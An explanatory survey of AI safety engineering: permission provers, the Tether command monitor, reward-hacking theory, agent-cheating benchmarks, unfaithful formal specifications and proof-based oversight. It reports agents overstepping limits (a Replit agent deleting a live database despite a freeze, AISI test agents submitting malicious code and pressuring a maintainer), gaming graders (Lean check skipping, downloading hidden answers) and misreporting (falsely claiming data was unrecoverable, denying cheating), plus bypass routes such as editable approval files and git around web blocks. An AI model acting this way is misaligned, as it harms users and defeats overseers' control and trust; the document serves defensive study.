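This works because memory cells are independent, so writing to x never changes y. Objects in an office can affect one another. A robot permitted to touch only the floor can still flood the room below, and one that bumps a table also disturbs the vase on it. The method suits software agents better, since files, databases and network addresses have names, and an operating system can refuse access to them.

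### Asking before changing something

A robot that changes only what it has permission to change might be unable to do its job. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) lets the robot ask a person what else it may change. The paper describes the world as a set of features, such as whether a carpet is clean or where a box stands. The robot knows that some features are free to change and that others are locked, but it doesn't know about the rest. It treats these unknown features as locked until a person frees them.

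The planner then searches for the best policy that never enters a state in which a locked or unknown feature has changed. It uses a linear program whose variables x(s, a) measure how often the policy takes action a in state s. Setting x(s, a) = 0 for every forbidden state rules those states out, whereas a penalty only lowers the score of a policy that enters them.

Zhang and colleagues also work out what the robot should ask when it may ask its user only one question, about at most k features. Suppose k is 1 and the robot has three routes to a spill. The corridor takes ten minutes and changes nothing that the robot is unsure it may change. Moving a box out of the way takes seven minutes, and crossing a carpet with wet wheels takes four.

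If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the box is free. The robot then takes ten minutes, but asking about the box would have let it finish in seven, so its regret is three minutes. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the box is locked and the carpet is free, and its regret is six minutes. The robot should therefore ask about the carpet.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithm always finds the question with the smallest worst-case regret. In 1,500 simulated trials on a grid with ten carpets, it matched an exhaustive search wherever they ran both, and it was much faster. The regret guarantee is about how useful the question is. The locked features keep the robot safe, so if a shortcut in the calculation produces a poor question, the robot may waste time but will not change anything it shouldn't. A follow-up, *Querying to Find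 a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers robots that start without a safe policy. They ask questions until they find a safe policy or prove that none exists.

These guarantees assume that the robot has a complete model of its world. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the cat can escape if the robot leaves a door open. If the model includes the door but not the cat, a user may say that opening the door is fine without realising that the robot will leave it open.

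### Permission policies for software agents

For a software agent, the features are resources such as files and web services, and the locks are permissions. Agents that work for hours often ask for more permissions, and each request seems harmless to a busy reviewer. Watson, who works on NVIDIA's OpenShell software for isolating agents, describes a prover that checks the requested changes with Z3, an SMT solver. The prover builds on work at Amazon Web Services, which applied such methods to access policies for cloud servers and storage.

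The basic check is a containment query. To find out whether a new policy permits anything outside a boundary that the operator has set, the solver looks for a request r such that

new(r) ∧ ¬boundary(r)

If the check finds a request that the new policy allows but the boundary forbids, the operator has a concrete example of the excess permission. If no such request exists, the new policy stays within the boundary for every request the model can express. NVIDIA has since decided to write its policies in Cedar, an open policy language. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives as one reason that comparison between Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always produce an answer. Policies about the order of events are planned but not yet available.

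*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) similarly uses an SMT solver to enforce companies' written rules on an agent's tool calls, because putting the rules in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow them. In an example from Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), a verifier checks the rule that nobody gets privileged access to production systems without approval. It finds a counterexample in which a user who belongs to no group makes a privileged production request without approval.

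### Can the agent delete the production database?

Checking each request separately can miss harm that takes several steps. Suppose a coding agent maintains a shop's website. It is allowed to read any file in the project and run commands on any database it has a password for. One of the project's configuration files contains the password for the production database, which holds the live customer data.

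Let k mean that the agent has this password, and let d mean that it has deleted the production database. Both are false at the start. Reading the configuration file makes k true. A command on the production database requires k to be true and can make d true. No other action changes k or d.

The operator asks the solver whether any permitted sequence makes d true. No one-step sequence does, but the solver finds a two-step counterexample in which the agent reads the file and then deletes the database, both of which the policy permits.

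Suppose the operator now blocks access to the configuration file. The solver could check sequences of three steps, four steps and so on, but this would never end. To cover every length at once, the operator needs an invariant, a statement I that is true at the start and that every permitted action preserves. The solver then looks for a single step that breaks it:

I(s) ∧ permitted(s, a) ∧ s′ = next(s, a) ∧ ¬I(s′)

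The statement "k and d are both false" works. With the file blocked, no permitted action gives the agent the password, and without the password no action deletes the database. The solver finds no violation, so no permitted sequence of actions, of any length, can delete the database. The weaker statement "d is false" isn't enough, because it allows a state in which the agent already has the password and can delete the database in one step.

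The operator could instead leave the password where it is and require a manager's approval for each production command. But if the system stores approvals in a file that the agent can edit, the solver will find a three-step sequence in which the agent reads the password, writes the approval and deletes the database.

Each of these answers depends on a complete list of ways to delete a database. The agent might erase the files on the server's disk, restore an empty backup, or edit a script that another program runs every night with its own password. A permission on one layer can also undo a restriction on another. For example, a policy might block all write requests to GitHub's web interface but still allow the program git to connect to GitHub. Git uses its own protocol, so an agent with a suitable access token can upload code anyway.

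### Checking what a command does

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by observing what commands do instead of predicting it from their text. The system runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into 11 types of abstract action, such as read, copy, delete and upload. If the policy permits every action the command took, Tether applies the changes. Otherwise it discards them.

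Whether the policy permits a command can depend on what the agent did earlier. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, overwrites it with a confidential inventory and runs the same upload command again. Tether permits the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy passed the label "sensitive" from the inventory to the report. The label would also have carried over if the agent had copied the inventory through several temporary files first.

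To verify a policy, an engineer describes a bad state, and a language model tries to write a proof that no permitted sequence of actions reaches it. The proof assistant Lean then checks the proof. Sistla and colleagues used this method to prove that seven invariants of their 24-rule policy hold for action sequences of any length. One invariant is that the agent never modifies, creates or deletes anything on a protected path, apart from listed exceptions.

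They replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two collections, some of which included an attack, and compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor in Claude Code that uses a language model:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode with its default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy as text | 89.2% | 3.5% |

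The comparison favours Tether because Sistla and colleagues included only runs whose actions it can model. They also refined the policy on benchmark runs, so the policy may do worse on new tasks. Some false alarms come from commands that search every file in a folder. The system can't determine whether the agent used the secret files among them, so it treats them as used.

The Lean proofs cover the abstract actions but not the translation from real commands into those actions. When Sistla and colleagues had another AI agent attack an early version, 40% of its attempts succeeded. One gap involved hard links, which give a single file two names, so that it looks like two separate resources. After two rounds of repairs, none of the attempts succeeded, but these tests don't prove that every possible attack would fail.

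Tether also can't yet allow database queries while forbidding deletions, though it could protect the shop's customer data by blocking every connection to the database. It covers only a single agent, so it doesn't address teams of agents whose permissions are harmless separately but can cause harm when combined.

### Two incidents

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent, when questioned afterwards, wrote that it had run database commands without permission.

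A permission rule would have prevented the deletion. The freeze was an instruction to a language model that still had write access to the production database. Database servers can revoke that access, and "no writes to production during a freeze" is easy to specify. A proof would mainly help to find remaining ways to get write access, such as a password in a file. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reported that Replit's chief executive promised to separate the agent from production systems.

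The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a way to undo database changes, and the software engineer Jack Vanlightly writes that Lemkin used it and got his data back. A measure of lost options that took this feature into account might have given the deletion only a small penalty, because the old data could still be restored. The false message could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it, and no rule about database access would have blocked it.

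The other incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. It was testing how well AI agents could solve a security challenge on a simulated network. The agents had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, a model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

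Here too, a rule confining the agents to the simulated network would have worked. One of Tether's seven invariants similarly limits an agent to a list of approved hosts. But the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which Anthropic describes as standard in its cyber tests at the time, so a prover would have confirmed that the agents stayed within their permissions. The institute has since ended the practice and now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

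Cutting the connection is harder when an agent needs the internet for its work. Programmers submit code to other people's projects and argue for its acceptance every day. An agent allowed to do the same would use the same websites and kinds of request whether its code was useful or malicious. A policy could forbid the agent from creating accounts, but whether its code is malicious depends on what the code does.

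### Harm through permitted actions

Sistla and colleagues call such cases semantic attacks. By their count, 28.2% of the runs in one of their collections and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content, so no formal monitor can check them. They suggest adding a language model to make that judgement, but any guarantee would then hold only if the model judged correctly.

An email can do harm in the same way. Suppose an office agent may email the building's tenants, and it tells them that the lift has passed its safety inspection when nobody has inspected it. Every permission check succeeds because the tenants are on the approved list and the message contains no secrets. To block the email, the policy would have to specify the harm itself, which here is a false belief about whether the lift is safe.

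Engineers could restrict the agent to a notice with fixed wording, fill in the date and result from the inspection records, and prove that the notice always matches those records. The agent could then no longer answer a tenant's question in its own words. If they let it write freely, even a rule against false statements would not be enough, because the rule would allow "Inspectors have found no faults in the lift" when no inspector had ever looked at it.

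## Reward hacking: when the written objective is wrong

An email about a lift can obey a rule against false statements and still mislead the tenants. This gap between a rule and its purpose matters more when the rule also determines a system's reward, because training then strengthens any behaviour that scores well, whether or not it serves that purpose. If the cleaning robot earns a point for every minute its camera detects no mess, there are several ways it could earn points without cleaning, and a proof can rule out only some of them.

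### Bugs, tampering and wrong objectives

The program that calculates the score may contain a bug. Suppose it stores the score in a single byte, which holds numbers from 0 to 255, and subtracts a point for each new mess. Subtracting a point from 0 then gives 255, so a robot that makes enough mess reaches the top score. Verifying the scoring program would remove this bug, as it would the buffer overflow in Amodei and colleagues' example.

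The robot may also interfere with the equipment that produces its score, for instance by overwriting the file that stores the score. Researchers call this reward tampering, and the main defence is to isolate that equipment from the robot. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the grader rebuilds each agent's program from its source code. It runs the program under a user account that can neither write to the reward file nor read the expected outputs, and it ends the agent's processes before computing the reward. Engineers could prove that such access rules have no gaps, much as they can for an agent's permissions.

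Finally, the scoring code may be correct and out of the robot's reach while the objective is wrong. A robot that sweeps crumbs under a rug leaves nothing for the camera to detect, so it earns its points under the formula its designers wrote. Verifying the scoring code and isolating it from the robot would not prevent this.

The boundary between these cases isn't sharp. Covering the camera is tampering if the camera counts as part of the scoring equipment, but it also satisfies an objective that mentions only visible mess. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls a similar boundary fuzzy, because the reward and the limits on the environment together define the task.

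*BenchShield* (2026) describes two agents that received full marks even though the verifier was isolated from them. One had to prove a theorem in Lean. The file it submitted switched on a debugging option that makes Lean skip its final check, then gave a term of the wrong type as the proof. The agent had permission to submit this file, so it did not have to break into the verifier. Preventing submissions from changing how the verifier checks them would solve this problem.

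The other agent had to work out which telecom records belonged together. It downloaded the hidden answers without crossing any technical barrier and built its submission from them. The submission passed all ten tests. Checking the submission alone could not expose this, because an honest agent could have submitted the same file.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a written objective, or proxy, can safely stand in for the true one. Let J(π) be the total true reward that policy π can expect, and J̃(π) its total under the proxy. The proxy is hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ with

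J̃(π) < J̃(π′) and J(π) > J(π′)

In words, changing from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 while lowering the true reward from 2 to 1. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy counts.

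This changes if the robot may choose at random:

| Policy | Proxy (attic and bedroom) | True reward (all three rooms) |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean only the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Clean only the attic half the time, otherwise nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Changing from the kitchen policy to the attic policy raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. If the designers rule out random choices, no change between the remaining policies does this, so the same proxy becomes safe.

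The general theorem covers all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. Here, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Suppose the robot cleans the attic, bedroom and kitchen with probabilities a, b and k. The proxy is a + b and the true reward is a + b + k. Raising a by 0.1 and lowering k by 0.2 raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.1. As long as the policy can vary a little in every direction, a change like this exists for any two non-constant rewards that rank policies differently.

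For the same reason, it doesn't help to consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic. For finite sets of policies, however, unhackable proxies that don't copy the true ranking generally exist. But to prove that a particular proxy is one of them, engineers need the true reward, which the designer was unable to write down.

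Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if a harmful change exists, whether or not training would find it. The definition also considers policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward, even though an agent learning to wash dishes, for example, is unlikely to learn how to solve climate change. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. They still conclude that reward functions learned from data are almost certainly hackable, and recommend validating any policy trained on one before using it.

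### Correlated proxies

Most proxies start out as reasonable measures. Bleach consumption, for example, may track how much cleaning gets done until a designer rewards it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to fail once somebody optimises it.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as the way people normally clean. A proxy must be correlated with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the paper's traffic example, the true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and a policy hacks the proxy if commutes take longer than with typical human drivers.

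Correlation limits the damage as long as the new policy stays close to the reference. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let ρ be their correlation. The proxy then splits into two parts:

proxy = ρ · true reward + √(1 − ρ²) · error

Under the reference policy, the error averages zero and is uncorrelated with the true reward. A new policy can shift the average error by at most √χ², where χ² measures how much its mix of situations and actions differs from the reference. It follows that

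gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)) / ρ

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.5, the true reward rises by at least 0.33 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. If the robot does something the reference policy never does, such as pouring bleach down the drain, χ² is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Someone also has to estimate ρ by judging the true reward in a sample of cases.

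*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition of hacking. It proves, under its assumptions, that a proxy corrected with feedback is no longer hackable. A robot that maximises the corrected proxy would then do at least as well as the reference policy, though possibly much worse than the best policy.

### How often current agents cheat

The widest recent comparison of AI agents is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. These are some of the results for the 20 models:

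| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's category is broader than reward hacking in the 2016 sense. Faisal describes an agent that had to free space in a shared build cache, a store of files that speeds up programming work. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Amodei and colleagues would probably call this a side effect, and a rule against deleting files in use would have prevented it.

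Rates of reward hacking vary greatly with the task. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges and audited all 1,518 runs. Without a warning, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. The average success rate was 41.5%, which falls to 26.1% if cheated runs are not counted as successes. Telling the models not to cheat, with a threat of automatic failure, reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more after this warning, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test system.

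In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute likewise reports cheating in all its capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that most of the five models tested would not admit it when asked.

Cheating can have consequences outside the test. InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) says that OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also mentions an Anthropic study in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

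### An invented constant

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that had to produce a hash, the apparently random string that a hash function computes from an input. The agent had a clue to how the string began. It made up a starting constant that nothing in the task justified, then computed a chain of hashes from it, and the result matched the clue.

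Suppose such a clue gives the first four hexadecimal characters of the hash. About one constant in 65,536 would produce a match, so a program can find one almost immediately. If the specification were "the output begins with these four characters", a verifier could prove that the agent's program satisfies it. A 16-character clue would make a blind search take much longer, and comparing the whole hash with a hidden answer would make it infeasible. Either change strengthens the specification, which a better proof of the original specification would not do.

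An agent can receive an undeserved pass without reward hacking. The same paper describes cases in which the grader was too weak, but there was no evidence that the agent had exploited the weakness. An audit that counted these cases as cheating would report a higher rate of cheating for the same behaviour.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker is an appealing source of reward because an agent can't get it to accept an invalid proof, but it checks only whether the proof fits the formal statement. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model earned rewards for programs that passed a verifier for Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. The verifier worked correctly, but some specifications were so weak that a program could satisfy them without doing the task. In a problem about the area of a farm, the specification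 contained a helper function that calculated the answer, and the model could call it.

An agent that also writes the statement has even more freedom. For example, a continuous function f on a non-empty compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1, reaches a maximum, which means that there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) contrasts this theorem with a version that reverses the order, so that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x). This version is trivially true, since x can equal y. A checker accepts a proof of either version, and the trivial one is much easier to prove.

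A translation can even make a false claim provable. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a correct reasoning step that uses 3^x = 5 to conclude that 3^(x+2) = 45. It then changes 45 to 51, which makes the step false, because the real number x ≈ 1.465 satisfies 3^x = 5 and gives 3^(x+2) = 45.

Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, made x a natural number. The formal claim then becomes, in effect:

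for every natural number x, if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51

No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, because 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is 9. A statement of the form "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so this one is true for every natural number x, and Lean accepts a proof of it. When the step still contained the correct value of 45, Kimina had made x a real number.

Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. To measure it, they took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had checked, and had GPT-5.2 write a false version of each. Eight models translated both versions into Lean, and a proving program tried to prove or refute each translation. If the program proved the translation of a false step, the model had silently corrected that step. All four specialised translation models made many silent corrections, and the one that handled correct steps best was also the most prone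 to them. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, made significantly fewer.

The method finds real errors but misses others. For example, a system that translated every true step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

### How often models write unfaithful specifications

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested how well GPT-5.2 could translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, given tools for searching and for testing its translations. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but two AI judges both considered only 57.7% faithful. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that Lean accepted and the judges rejected, and confirmed 54 as errors. Feedback from Lean produced most of the improvement in well-formed translations, but nearly half of that improvement came from translations that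 failed the faithfulness test, so repairing a statement until it compiles can change what it means.

Newer models do much better. With GPT-5.2 as the only judge, 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5 were acceptable, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 working without tools. Two AI models then reviewed the 54 well-formed translations from these newer models that GPT-5.2 had rejected. They classified only 4 as translation errors, so most of the apparent errors were the judge's mistakes.

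Software specifications are harder to judge by reading, so in *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) ran them on test cases. They gave models 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and asked for two conditions, one describing valid inputs and one describing correct outputs. A faithful specification has to accept valid inputs and correct outputs and reject all others. The wrong outputs in the tests came mostly from real programs that contestants had broken with specially chosen inputs.

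In their example, a program has to find the first position of 20 in the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. Counting from zero, the answer is 1. If the specification requires only that the chosen position contain 20, 3 would also satisfy it, so a verifier could approve a program that finds the wrong position.

| Model | Accepts everything it should | Also rejects everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
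| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Writing the specification was often harder for the models than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex could write a correct Python solution for 153 of the 187 problems it had specified wrongly. When it judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 faulty ones. The models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra, and each had a budget of only $2.50 per problem.

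In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) asked what the label "verified" means when a model writes both the program and its specification. They reproduced a published method with Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 simple programming problems, with ten attempts at each. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition (a condition the program's output must satisfy), so the verifier had proved properties such as termination but nothing general about whether the answers were right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification.

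The other 98.1% could still be useful. The check would reject a useful condition written directly into the program, and it would accept a meaningless one with the right name. The prompt also came from a method that doesn't ask for postconditions. Of all attempts, 92.6% passed the basic tests, but the verifier's approval was not the reason to trust them.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which rejects any program whose postconditions never refer to the specification. On two collections of Rust programming problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. The conversion to Rust or the tests themselves may have caused some of these failures, and weak specifications could explain others. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only a result of at least 0, so a program that returns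 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes verification.

### Checking the specification

The simplest countermeasure is a vacuity check. For a claim of the form "if P, then Q", a solver looks for a case in which P is true. If P says that x is a natural number with 3^x = 5, the solver would find no such case and could flag the claim as empty. For a program, the solver looks for an output that the postcondition rejects. *SpecRL* (2026) gives a model no reward for specifications that accept every output or no input. Without this rule, an empty specification that passes the verifier can score higher than a serious attempt that fails, so training may favour empty ones. A faulty specification can still pass the vacuity check. For example, requiring the largest number in a list to be at least 0 isn't vacuous, because it rules out negative answers.

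Testing the specification against wrong programs catches many such weak conditions. Engineers take a working program, introduce errors and count how many of the faulty versions the specification rejects. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, and the specification only requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. It rejects a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] but accepts one that returns 8, so it should also require the result to be in the list. *P³* (2026) bases half of its quality score for specifications on the share of faulty programs they reject, and the other half on a language model's review. *DafnyCert* (2026) produces certificates of a specification's strength that others can check without trusting the system that made them.

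Graders also have to stop an agent from changing the statement after people have approved it. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for verified software, restores the original specification before grading and lists the axioms each proof relies on. It also looks for agents that redefine the symbol ≤ so that any claim of the form "a ≤ b" is easy to prove, which changes the specification's meaning without changing its text.

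None of these checks establishes that the specification matches what the user wanted. *claimcheck* (2026) uses one model to describe the formal specification in English without access to the original request, and another to compare that description with the request. A model that has been given the request "sort a list" tends to describe the specification as requiring sorting, even if a program that always returns an empty list would also satisfy it. Separating the two jobs reduces this bias, but both models can still make mistakes.

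In larger AI-written verification projects, agents' checks of their own work are weak evidence that it is correct. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes errors that passed all of the agents' own checks and were found only through independent review and testing.

People therefore still review the statements. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports an error in AI-written code for FrodoKEM, an encryption method. The specification fixed the number of bits per coefficient at two, which is correct only for the smallest version of the method. Every proof succeeded, and the smallest version passed its standard tests, but the tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake. According to the paper, the human's main duty is to check the specification against the published standard.

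Reviewers can disagree about whether a formal translation matches even a single sentence. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, three people independently compared 59 textbook statements with their Lean translations, and each pair of reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of them. Those reviewers had a precise text to compare with. Someone reviewing a formal definition of a clean office would not, and would have to decide whether it should count crumbs under the rug, the smell of bleach or papers that the robot has stacked in the wrong order.

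## Scalable oversight: checking work that people cannot inspect

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising work when there is too much of it for people to inspect. A programmer can't read a million lines of code that an AI agent wrote overnight, for example. For some kinds of work, formal proof solves this problem, because a supervisor can rely on a proof without reading it.

### Finding a proof and checking one

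Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given the answer, 83 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, a small program called the kernel checks every step and accepts only those that follow a fixed set of rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore considers proofs one of the best uses of language models.

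The supervisor reads the theorem, its definitions and its assumptions, and leaves the proof to the kernel, the program that checks it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof that Claude wrote in 11 days. Claude produced 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, but the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, has 17.4 million lines. Six checkers accepted it, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

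A person still has to read the formal theorem to check that it says what was intended. Novaknown also reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, or 13%, did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. The kernel can't detect this kind of error because the paper is not part of its input.

### No crashes in 123 libraries

Anthropic and Theorem applied this form of supervision to ordinary software in a collaboration that Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents. They started from existing fuzz harnesses, which test a library on random input, and turned the expected outcome of each test into a formal property of the compiled program:

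for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion

Claude then wrote a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work covered 239 harnesses across 123 libraries in Google's OSS-Fuzz project and took a few weeks. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

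The proofs run to around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The report gives a total of roughly 180 million lines, whereas Keles (2026) writes of a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*.

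A proof attempt fails if the program has a bug that violates the property, so the project also uncovered bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and repaired hundreds that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. When Claude had to patch a library before completing the proof, the proof covers only the patched version, and users who haven't updated are still running the faulty one.

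Two smaller results covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves. The proof could not show that this description was correct, so the researchers validated it by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the ordinary one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences were known edge cases.

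The no-crash theorem doesn't require a library to do its job, so an XML reader that ignored every file and exited would satisfy it unless the harness contained an assertion that ruled this out. The harness might also use the library in only one way, as Lim and colleagues showed with their stream reader. The model of the computer covers single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory on a RISC-V processor, and it leaves out hardware faults. It also assumes static linking, so each program contains its own copy of the library code it needs.

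Anthropic acknowledges that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM" and link them dynamically to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much harder verification is in that setting. A function that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions with the simpler library and processor that Anthropic used. The glibc version used on Leip's x86 machine takes 316, including 45 jumps.

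Leip's team has proved a security property of a complete x86 program, but the program is single-threaded and statically linked. The theorem assumes one model of processor and a kernel that never refuses certain requests for memory. It also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, before the program's own code runs.

### Twenty person-years

Before language models could write proofs, the standard example of a verified program was seL4, the operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years. By comparison, a few weeks for 239 programs looks like a drastic reduction in effort.

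The two projects proved very different things, however. The seL4 proof establishes that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is far more than not crashing. Its developers have also proved that the kernel stops one application from interfering with another's data, or learning it, without permission. Proofcraft (2026), the company that maintains the proofs, completed the proof about learning data for 64-bit ARM processors in August 2026, a year after the interference proof and two years after the proof of basic correctness. These proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, and they don't cover secrets that leak through timing. Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification, warns that people mean many different things when they call a system formally verified.

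### Signal's encryption code

A project at Google DeepMind came closer to the ambition of seL4. In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that AI agents had verified the core protections of the messaging service Signal down to machine instructions. According to the technical report, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes the specification under human guidance. Other agents then search for proofs without supervision, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

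The properties concern attackers, so they are harder to state than the absence of crashes. Forward secrecy, for example, means someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means the conversation becomes private again after such a theft, once the two phones have exchanged new keys.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, although the figure in the announcement is only "over three million". The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor. That is about 250 lines of proof for every trusted line. A team could read the 26,000 lines of formal definitions, though it would be a lot of work.

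| Project | Code | Property | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | An operating-system kernel | Does what its specification requires and keeps applications apart | Hardware faults, leaks through timing |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 test programs for 123 libraries | Never crashes on inputs under 64 MB | Threads, dynamic linking, wrong results |
| AlphaProof Code | A test program built from Signal's library | Keeps one-to-one messages secret and authentic | Group chats, the phone apps, key generation, side channels |

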